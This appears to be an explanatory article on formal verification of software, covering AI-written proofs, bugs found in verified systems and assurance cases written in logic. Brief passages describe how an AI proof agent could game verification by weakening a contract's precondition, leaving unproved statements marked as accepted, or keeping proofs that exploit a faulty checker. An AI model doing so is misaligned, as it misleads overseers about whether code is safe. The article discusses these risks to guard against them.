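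A more basic limit is that a program can exit normally with a wrong answer. The pump's original code delivers 259 units of insulin without crashing or misusing memory, so it would satisfy a theorem of this kind. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave but rarely fails in a way that automatic tools can detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding these faults with language models, and the simplest worked best.

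Anthropic's project also included two stronger results, each of which needed a fuller specification. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The team then compared this interpreter with the usual Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining differences, in roughly 850 programs, were all known edge cases.

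### How AI agents write proofs

A language model could make many mistakes in a proof of 600,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that these mistakes hardly matter, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Program code has no comparable check, so a faulty program can run for years before anyone notices.

An agent works much as a human proof engineer does. It reads the statement, looks for useful facts that others have already proved, writes some proof steps and runs the proof assistant, which returns either an error or a list of what remains to be shown. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent for Rocq and describes the problems with two simpler methods. A model that writes the whole proof at once can keep to an overall plan, but a single wrong name or misapplied rule makes the proof fail. A model that sees the proof assistant's response after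 every step avoids this, but in a long proof its errors accumulate and it can pursue an unproductive approach for too long. RAIN lets a language model write, inspect and repair a proof as a programmer would.

Large proofs also need organisation. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports on agents that verified parts of a widely used compression library. The agents took 1,595 sessions over 70 days to prove that 22 functions use memory safely. Each session had access only to what earlier ones had written down, so the researchers had agents leave notes for the next session. They also gave agents single goals to prove outside the main development, and checked only the parts that had changed. People controlled the models and each function's contract.

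That division of work matters because an agent can also succeed by weakening the statement it has to prove. An agent asked to prove the pump's original code correct, and allowed to edit its contract, could add the precondition that a request never exceeds 245 units. The proof would then be valid, because all 55 fatal combinations involve larger requests, but the pump would be as dangerous as before. Proof assistants also let users mark a statement as accepted without proof, which is useful during development, and an agent could leave such a mark in place. The liblzma researchers report that none remained in their 22 proofs.

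*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written by AI, treats the AI agent as unreliable and requires its work to pass several checks that it cannot easily game. The paper explains that proof is the strongest check because it covers all inputs. The researchers also ran the code on examples with published answers, tested whether it could communicate with independent programs such as OpenSSL, and looked for differences in running time that might reveal a secret. A proof can miss an error in the specification, but the error is less likely to go unnoticed when the code has to communicate with a program that someone else wrote.

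### AlphaProof Code and the Signal messenger

Two phones that use Signal first agree on a shared key through a handshake called PQXDH, which includes a method meant to resist quantum computers. A second procedure, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth.

Experts had already analysed the handshake's design. In *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) modelled it in two verification tools, ProVerif and CryptoVerif, found some issues and worked with Signal's developers to improve it. Their analysis did not cover the code, so a programmer could still forget one of the design's checks or perform it on the wrong data.

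Google DeepMind's project connects the design to the compiled code. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, divide the work as follows:

1. An agent writes the specification in Lean, with people guiding it.
2. A formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set, defines what each machine instruction does.
3. A team of other agents searches for proofs without human help.
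4. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The last step prevents the trick with the pump's contract, because an agent's proof does not count if the statement is easier than the approved one.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction definitions that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a looser figure of over three million lines. The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

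#### Symbolic and computational proofs

The project used two kinds of security proof, which differ in what they let an attacker do.

A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect locked box. The attacker can read, block and replace every message, but can take apart or combine messages only by listed rules. One rule might be that anyone who has an encrypted message and its key can obtain the contents. The proof shows that no sequence of permitted steps reveals the secret. It doesn't account for lucky guesses, and it can miss an attack that uses a step the rules omit. With some ciphers, for instance, flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the original, so an attacker can alter a message without reading it.

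In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker can run any program that finishes in a realistic time. Such an attacker could guess a key by luck, so the aim is to show that the chance of success is tiny. The usual method is to show that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its building blocks.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker watches *n* conversations and has an advantage ε over guessing when telling apart two possible messages in one of them. A second program can guess at random which conversation that is and use the attacker to break the underlying cipher with an advantage of at least ε/*n*. If nobody can break the cipher with an advantage above 2<sup>−100</sup>, then ε is at most *n* × 2<sup>−100</sup>. For 2<sup>40</sup> conversations, about a trillion, that is 2<sup>−60</sup>, or less than one in a billion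 billion.

For Signal, the computational proofs cover the handshake and the Triple Ratchet together, against attackers with ordinary computers. They show that outsiders cannot read or forge messages. They also establish forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that later messages become safe again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys. All of these results depend on stated assumptions about the ciphers and other building blocks. Signal's only guarantee against a future attacker with a quantum computer comes from a separate symbolic proof, which shows only that the handshake stays secret and assumes encryption is unbreakable.

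#### Restored bugs and exclusions

To test whether their theorems could catch real mistakes, the researchers put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. For each, they obtained a machine-checked proof that the faulty version violates a symbolic security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean that the agents stopped too early. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers already knew about both.

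The theorems apply to a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's reference code, to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. They do not cover all of libsignal, and they exclude the phone app and key generation. Every theorem would remain true even if a phone produced predictable keys, which an attacker could compute and use to read everything. The agents marked about 1% of the code for closer human review.

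### Whether cheap proofs only move the difficulty

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise. Their example is an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model formalise some of Anthropic's code and obtained sixteen sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but object to the conclusion that the code is now correct, because the AI also chose what to prove. A valid proof of the wrong specification gives no protection, as with the pump's first proof.

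One reply is that people have much less to check. Leip points out that nobody needs to read the proofs, and that the statements about a program are far shorter. The description of the processor is longer, but engineers can write it once and use it for every program. This saves work, but what remains can be considerable. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs are more than twice the length of seL4's code, and a reader has to understand them well enough to notice what is missing.

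Proofs about machine code, like the one for seL4, also remove the need to trust the compiler and the definition of C. They do not help if somebody forgot to write down a requirement.

A second, independent checker guards against faults in a proof checker, but not against a wrong specification. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for the proofs that accompany small programs users load into the Linux kernel. Keel's developers proved it sound, then ran it alongside another checker on about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs. Keel never crashed or hung. The comparison exposed five bugs in the other checker, two of which no other method had found.

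Planting bugs in code is a way to test whether the specification is strong enough to catch them. If the pump's makers had planted the wrapping fault in their code, they would have seen that the faulty version still satisfied "the stored total never exceeds 10", and so that this specification was too weak. The method works only for mistakes that somebody thinks of planting.

Engineers can similarly test a model by comparing it with the real system. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the interpreter. The project produced 418 bug reports, around 55 of them about faults that let ordinary Python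 code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

The same project also shows where the objection is strongest. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever this interpreter does. Tests can confirm that a Lean copy behaves like the original, but neither tests nor proofs can determine what the original should have done in an odd case. Apple could compare its code with two published standards, and Anthropic could reuse harnesses that programmers had already written, but for most software somebody still has to decide what counts as correct.

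Even in cryptography, where good specifications are common, a "verified" label can mislead. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes vulnerabilities in libraries that Cryspen had promoted as verified, though it presents one side of a bitter dispute.

### Correct code for an insecure scheme

The algorithm in a standard can itself be breakable. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026. One researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack with 60 hours of computation, at a cost of about $100,000. It effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with a nominal strength of 128 bits, that would reduce an attacker's work from 2<sup>128</sup>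 steps to 2<sup>64</sup>, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK had not yet been deployed, and its designers withdrew it the day after publication.

The attack was on the mathematics of HAWK and did not depend on a programming mistake. If engineers had verified an implementation of HAWK by Apple's method, the attack would not have invalidated their proof. The code would still have computed exactly the signatures that HAWK's description specified, but those signatures would have been easier to forge than anyone had thought.

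Before Apple's engineers write any code, they require an algorithm to have strong theoretical support and to have withstood sustained attempts by researchers to break it. Once the code is written, they check whether it follows the standard. A proof can establish this, but even the computational proofs about Signal show only that the protocol is as strong as its building blocks, and confidence in those comes from years of failed attacks. An assurance case that relies on such a building block therefore needs review whenever someone publishes a better attack, even if neither the code nor its proof has changed.

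## Bugs found in verified software

Several groups have searched for faults in software that others had proved correct, and all of them found some. The most common cause was unverified code alongside the proved code. The other causes were wrong specifications, models that left out part of the program's environment, and faults in proof-checking tools.

### How people searched

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. They generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably at fault. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation, such as following a null pointer,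 after which the C standard lets a program do anything. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. They found that every compiler, including CompCert, had produced wrong code without a warning.

The computers in a distributed system have to keep shared data consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by running the systems while a tool duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and made operating system calls fail.

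In 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software reviewed libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which had verified parts of libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen faults, eleven of them new.

### Unverified code at the edges

In 2011, CompCert's proof did not cover all of its front end, the part that reads C code and works out the type of each value. Yang and colleagues found six bugs there that made CompCert compile programs incorrectly. One affected a comparison between −1 and a value that is always 0 or 1. In C, −1 is the smaller number, but the compiled program treated it as 4,294,967,295, making it the larger. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such type conversions.

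Eleven of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the proved protocol to the network and the disk. Verdi's server read each client request with a single call to the operating system and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. It also cleared its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems that keep several copies of their data to stay available. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs.

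Nine of Kobeissi's thirteen faults were also in unverified code, and one caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. A valid signature contains only numbers below a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version of the scheme. libcrux used a limit of 262,066 because a programmer had doubled a constant. Decoding never produces a number above 131,072, so the check could not reject anything. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), a malicious signer could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other software refused. Cryspen had marked the low-level arithmetic for verification but not the code that decides whether a signature is valid. It fixed the fault in March.

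Cryspen had a similar experience with HACL\*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reports that over nine years, the developers twice found errors in the library's specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany 135,000 lines of generated code.

The language used to write a proof can also have unverified parts. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan reported on kirancodes.me the results of fuzz-testing a compression library that has proofs in Lean. A 156-byte ZIP file caused a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

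### Gaps in the model

Two of CompCert's bugs came from its model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction stores an offset in sixteen bits, so the offset cannot go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into their binary form, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted.

Verdi had a fault of this kind too. A server could crash when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code overflowed the stack. The proof did not cover memory use.

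A gap in a model did far more harm in Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a session key. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, then starts numbering its packets. To encrypt each packet, it uses the key and the packet number to produce a string of bits, *k*. No two packets should be encrypted with the same *k*.

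If the fourth message does not arrive, the access point sends the third one again. In the KRACK attack of 2017, an attacker made use of this to have a device install the same key a second time. The packet numbers then started again from the beginning, and the device reused old values of *k*. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the device encrypts packets *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the same *k*, the attacker sees

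*c*₁ = *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ ⊕ *k*.

XORing *c*₁ and *c*₂ cancels *k*, so *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂. An attacker who can guess one packet can calculate the other without knowing the key.

The handshake had a formal security proof, and KRACK did not contradict it. The proof established that the session key stays secret and that the device and the access point confirm each other's identity, and both remained true during the attack. *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a white paper on KRACK, explains that the proof did not model when a device should install the key. The reference page *KRACK* adds that the standard did not forbid installing the key twice, so a programmer could follow the standard and still produce a vulnerable device.

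*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presented the first model detailed enough to reveal KRACK. It includes key installation and lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers, whereas symbolic proofs usually treat encryption as unbreakable. The attack appears in the model when the countermeasures are left out, and the researchers proved that the handshake with countermeasures resists KRACK and a larger class of attacks. They knew which details to include because KRACK had already been discovered. Before its disclosure in 2017, nothing had singled out key installation in a standard of more than three thousand pages.

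Kobeissi found that libcrux's model of Intel-type processors defined a multiplication as *x* × *x* instead of *x* × *y*. He argues that proofs based on this definition could accept incorrect code. But the solver received only unproved statements describing ordinary multiplication, not this definition, and he gives no example of faulty code that passed verification.

### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

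IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. The code filtered out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If such a program controlled an insulin dispenser, a repeated network packet could cause a second dose. IronFleet's developers said they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require each request to be carried out only once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The second specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program asserted a condition that the preceding line had already checked, so the assertion could never fail.

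Specifications were also at the centre of the libcrux dispute. Kobeissi published his first criticisms on 5 February 2026, and a week later Bhargavan replied for Cryspen: "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". The same day, Kobeissi listed three in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). (CE Labs is a company that Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced in June as a spin-off for cryptographic engineering.)

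One of the three concerned ML-KEM, which shortens some numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>*d*</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor to the dividend, divide, and discard the remainder. Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, which is correct only when dividing by 3,329. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, it gives 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0. Kobeissi overstates the error when he writes that the specification's results differ from the standard's on every input, since they agree on more than two-thirds of inputs when *d* = 11.

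The running code rounded correctly but the specification did not, so an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed. Cryspen's build did not catch this because it accepted the module without checking its proof. The second fault, a missing step in the specification of encryption, survived for the same reason. The third was a false statement inside a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The build also skipped that proof by default.

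Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "verified code" means the program that runs, since none of the three faults was in that program. His account of Cryspen's process is harder to reconcile with the evidence. He wrote that all the code must be reverified before the developers accept any change, but Kobeissi found that no automated check ever enabled the slow proofs. Cryspen had also promised more in its publicity than its proofs could support. On an older product page, it called libcrux formally verified and "free of bugs", and in a later version it claimed only to eliminate certain bugs from "large sections of its codebase".

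Kobeissi has commercial interests, since his company sells audits of cryptographic software and in May released a competitor to hpke-rs. Still, Cryspen fixed several of the faults, and a security advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*, credits him as the first to report two of them. He found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but says Amazon managed them better by documenting what its proofs cover and running those proofs automatically.

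### Faults in the proof tools

IronFleet's build tool could declare any program correct, even one that asserted a falsehood. It read the verifier's output only as far as the line that gave the number of errors. When the underlying solver crashed, the verifier printed zero errors on that line and reported the crash on a later one. The solver crashed every time on some installations, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

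Translators are another weak point. Cryspen's tool hax converts Rust code into the proof language F\* in 35 steps, and Symbolic Software (2026) notes that nobody has proved that the steps preserve the code's meaning.

A fault in a proof assistant's kernel could undermine any proof that the kernel accepts. People usually demonstrate such a fault by proving False, a statement that can never hold. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can also accept a proof that the pump's original code never gives an overdose.

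Lean's developers fixed two such faults in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, revealed the second when he published it on 25 July. Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), the kernel had not checked that a value was the right kind of record when a proof extracted a field from it.

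A second checker gives only partial protection. The independent checker nanoda did not have the kernel's fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that fault and a different one in nanoda. Lean's notes describe the danger as a malicious program, and an honest author is unlikely to write such a proof by accident. This is less clear for an AI agent that tries millions of steps and keeps whatever the checker accepts.

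A fault outside a proof assistant's kernel can be enough to make it accept an invalid proof. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The proof exploited a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text.

Rocq, whose kernel checked the AI-written proofs about 123 libraries, had a comparable problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a way to prove False that does not show up when a user asks Rocq to list a proof's assumptions. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records that the Linux distribution Fedora closed the issue in October with Rocq 9.3.0. None of these reports names a verified program whose proof depended on such a fault.

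### Do verified parts have fewer faults?

The three searches of whole systems found 37 faults, not counting a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not trace to a cause. Verdi's memory failure and libcrux's faulty multiplication count here as errors in the model.

| Software | Wrong specification | Wrong model | Unverified code | Faulty tool or unchecked proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
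| CompCert (wrong code only) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| All | 4 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 37 |

Unverified code accounts for about two-thirds of the faults and for most of those in each row of the table. Wrong specifications may be more common than the table shows, because running a program cannot reveal an error in its specification if the code is right. The counts also don't measure severity. KRACK, an attack missed because of a single omission from a model, was more serious than most of these crashes.

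The best evidence that proof reduces faults comes from the compilers, because Yang and colleagues tested them all with the same tool, Csmith. It found wrong-code errors in each commercial compiler within a few hours, but none in about six years of processor time on the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. The researchers had designed Csmith to exercise a compiler's optimising stages, and they found bugs in those stages of every tested compiler except CompCert. Csmith's test programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result does not extend to those.

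Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the three proved protocols and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems had far more features and users, and they did not search those systems in the same way. The libcrux case adds little evidence on this question because the build had skipped many of the proofs.

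None of these studies compared proved and unproved versions of the same component built by equally skilled teams. Engineers tend to verify small, precisely defined parts, which might have had fewer faults anyway. Still, there is good reason to expect proof to help. A single mistake can make unverified code violate its intended property, but, as Fonseca and colleagues point out, a proved component can do so only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides the mistake in the code.

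Fonseca and colleagues therefore concentrated their testing on the code that connects a proved component to everything else, which was usually a few hundred lines long. Tests of this code, the specifications and the verification tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

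## Assurance arguments written in formal logic

Most of the faults found in verified software were in parts that its proofs did not cover. In an assurance case, developers argue that those parts are good enough too. The case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in what they detected. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, concludes that human review of such arguments is not very reliable and that machines could help check them.

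### Two diagram notations

Developers can write an assurance argument as prose or as a table, but many draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both put the main claim at the top of a tree and the evidence at the bottom. They differ mainly in vocabulary:

| Role | GSN | CAE | Example from the invented insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that needs support | Goal | Claim | The wearer receives at most 10 units an hour |
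| Way in which smaller statements support it | Strategy | Argument | Follow the insulin from the code to the wearer |
| Support for a statement at the bottom | Solution | Evidence | Proof of the repaired dose check |

GSN also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, such as what counts as ordinary use of the pump. In CAE, a first attempt at the pump's argument might look like this:

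```
CLAIM: the wearer receives at most 10 units an hour
  ARGUMENT: follow the insulin from the code to the wearer
    CLAIM: the code releases at most 10 units an hour
      EVIDENCE: machine-checked proof of the repaired dose check
    CLAIM: the motor pushes out exactly what the code releases
      EVIDENCE: bench measurements
```

A drawing tool can confirm that every branch ends in evidence, but it cannot check whether the two lower claims are enough to support the top one, because the claims are written in ordinary sentences.

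### Finding a missing premise

To put the argument into logic, let *r* be the number of units the code releases in an hour, *m* the number the motor pushes out and *w* the number the wearer receives. The proof establishes *r* ≤ 10, and the bench measurements support *m* = *r*. The conclusion should be *w* ≤ 10.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. If an engineer asks a solver for numbers that satisfy both premises but not the conclusion, it can return *r* = 10, *m* = 10 and *w* = 12, because neither premise mentions *w*. The makers had assumed that insulin reaches the wearer only when the motor pushes it, but insulin can flow by itself if the pump is placed too high. They need a third premise, *w* ≤ *m*, with its own evidence, such as tests of a valve that prevents free flow. The conclusion then follows, because *w* ≤ *m* = *r* ≤ 10.

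Rushby found a gap in a short, published safety case when he began to write it in the language of a proof assistant. The case covers a control system with three hazards. Fault-tree analyses, which calculate how component failures could combine, put the probability of the catastrophic hazard below one in a million per year. A separate paragraph, which has no proper connection to the hazards, reports that the developers built the protection software to certain integrity levels. Rushby suggests that the fault trees assumed a low rate of software failure and that the integrity levels were meant to justify that assumption, but this reasoning is missing from the case.

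A checker can find more flaws when more of the argument's meaning is expressed in the logic. Suppose the pump's makers had used one symbol for each whole claim and written a rule that `code_within_limit` and `motor_accurate` together imply `no_overdose`. The argument would then have passed without the third premise, because the rule already contains the doubtful step.

### Deductive or inductive reasoning

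Rushby wants every step of an assurance argument to be deductively valid, so that only the premises remain in doubt. Others hold that these arguments are inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely but new evidence could still overturn it. *CoDefeater* (2024), a study of AI-generated objections to assurance cases, describes the inductive approach as typical.

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives an example of reasoning that most safety cases contain: the engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt acceptably with every hazard they identified, so they have dealt acceptably with every hazard. An accident caused by a hazard that nobody thought of would refute the conclusion, even if both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "the engineers identified every hazard" makes the argument deductive. Graydon objects that this "would merely relocate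 the unavoidable induction", since nobody can be sure that the new premise is true.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby deliberately make "all hazards have been identified" a side-claim, a separate statement that justifies a step in the argument. The evidence for it might be that experts diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They argue that if a step is inductive, meaning its premises only strongly suggest its conclusion, then either the step is fallacious or a premise is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. Their method's founding manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), nevertheless permits inductive steps where they are absolutely necessary.

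Moving the doubt makes it easier to add up but, as Graydon points out, does not reduce it. The conclusion of a deductive step can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If the doubts about the pump's three premises are 1%, 2% and 3%, the doubt about its conclusion is at most 6%. An inductive step has no such limit, because its conclusion can be false even when every premise is true.

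The limit is of little use for a large case, since doubts of 1% in each of a hundred premises add up to 100%. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, use the sum to direct effort to the weak parts of a case, not to decide whether to accept it.

### Assurance 2.0 and the CLARISSA tools

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building deductive assurance cases in CAE. Honeywell, the safety consultancy Adelard, the research institute SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas developed a suite of tools for it, called CLARISSA, with funding from DARPA. Authors may use only five kinds of step:

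- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The pump does not overdose its wearer" might become "the wearer receives at most 10 units in any sixty minutes".
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a specification with the code that implements it.
- Decomposition divides a claim by component, hazard or period of time.
- Calculation derives a claim about a value from claims about other values.
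- Evidence incorporation connects a piece of evidence to a claim about what somebody measured.

The authors then have to argue from what was measured to something useful. For the pump, this might be the step from "500 test doses were within 2% of the setting" to "the motor is accurate". One way to judge the evidence *E* for a claim *C* is to calculate

log [ P(*E* given *C*) / P(*E* given not-*C*) ].

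If an accurate motor passes the bench test 99% of the time and a faulty one passes 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 99, and a pass is strong evidence that the motor is accurate. If a faulty motor also passes 99% of the time, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so a pass gives no support to that claim.

#### From sentences to predicates

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates CLARISSA on ArduCopter, open-source software for drones. Each claim in the assurance case has entries for an object, a property and an environment. For "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. Language models can suggest these entries, though the researchers call this support limited.

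CLARISSA turns the entries and the structure of the diagram into a logic program. In simplified form, the top of the drone's case becomes the following rule, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
fit_for_purpose(software, environment) :-
    has_overarching_properties(software, environment),
    explored_as_means_of_compliance(overarching_properties, environment).
```

The "overarching properties" are that the software's requirements express what people intended, that the software meets them correctly, and that it is otherwise innocuous. The second condition is a side-claim about using these properties to show compliance. Pieces of evidence become facts, and the top claim becomes a query. The reasoning program s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim and, if it succeeds, explains how. If it fails, the user can query the claim's negation to find out why.

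Authors can also insert ready-made pieces of argument, which Assurance 2.0 calls theories. A theory about static analysis, for example, lists the evidence that its users must supply and the usual objections that they must answer. Murugesan and colleagues describe six automated checks:

| Check | What it looks for | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A top claim that does not follow, or an unresolved objection | The software's fitness for purpose |
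| Use of theories | A theory applied to the wrong kind of object or without its required evidence | A theory of static analysis |
| Consistency | Claims that contradict each other | "No vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | A missing property that a claim needs | Nothing shows that the software is innocuous |
| Completeness | A property that some objects of a type lack | The security assessment is not marked complete |
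| Compatible theories | Theories that should not appear together | Requirements testing and code coverage at different assurance levels |

Most of these checks use rules that experts have written about the subject, so they test more than the form of the argument. If the pump's makers turned the FDA's list of causes of trouble into adequacy rules, CLARISSA could expose the gap in the pump's case by reporting that no claim dealt with free flow, though it would still miss any cause that no rule covered.

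### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim or a step in an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, such as "an intruder could overwrite `total`". An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as "the meter on the test bench was out of calibration". An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the reasoning, as free flow did in the pump's first argument.

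Assurance 2.0 allows a claim to be true, false or unsupported. A claim becomes unsupported if a defeater against it is unanswered or confirmed. It does not become false, because a confirmed doubt need not contradict the claim. For example, finding that a meter was uncalibrated does not show that the motor it measured is inaccurate. Refuting the defeater restores the claim's original status. The refuted defeater can stay in the case for future reviewers who may have the same doubt.

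Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. Their top claim, that the light is OK, rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring being OK. One defeater is the objection that any of the three might work now but soon fail. A second defeater counters part of this objection with evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. The switch and wiring could still fail, so the first defeater remains open and the top claim unsupported. The case then has to be extended to cover future failures. At the time of the May 2024 report, the CLARISSA software did not yet support reasoning about false claims, which this example requires.

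An unanswered defeater can block a case, but only if someone has thought of it. Bloomfield and colleagues compare finding defeaters to searching a system for hazards, and treat it as a separate task. *CoDefeater* tested language models as a source of defeaters in two case studies, including one about small drones. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters drawn from published cases, which could give reviewers a starting list, but leaves tests with users to future work. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each defeater, including who reviewed it, what triggers it, whether it arises after deployment and what risk remains.

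### Keeping a case up to date

When developers update software every week, a case about last month's version may no longer apply. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, connect CLARISSA to the automated process that builds and tests new versions. Their example is a simulated update that makes a program depend on log4j, a logging library with a known security vulnerability:

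1. A developer commits the new source code.
2. A tool called the Evidential Tool Bus detects the changed files and identifies the analyses that depend on them.
3. It reruns those analyses, which find that the program now violates one of its security properties.
4. Other tools store the new results with a record of where they came from.
5. CLARISSA generates a defeater and attaches it to the claim that relied on the property.

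The claim becomes unsupported, and so do the higher-level claims that depend on it. Resolute, a tool from DARPA's work on hack-resistant aircraft, likewise ties an argument to a model of the system, so a change in the design can make the argument fail.

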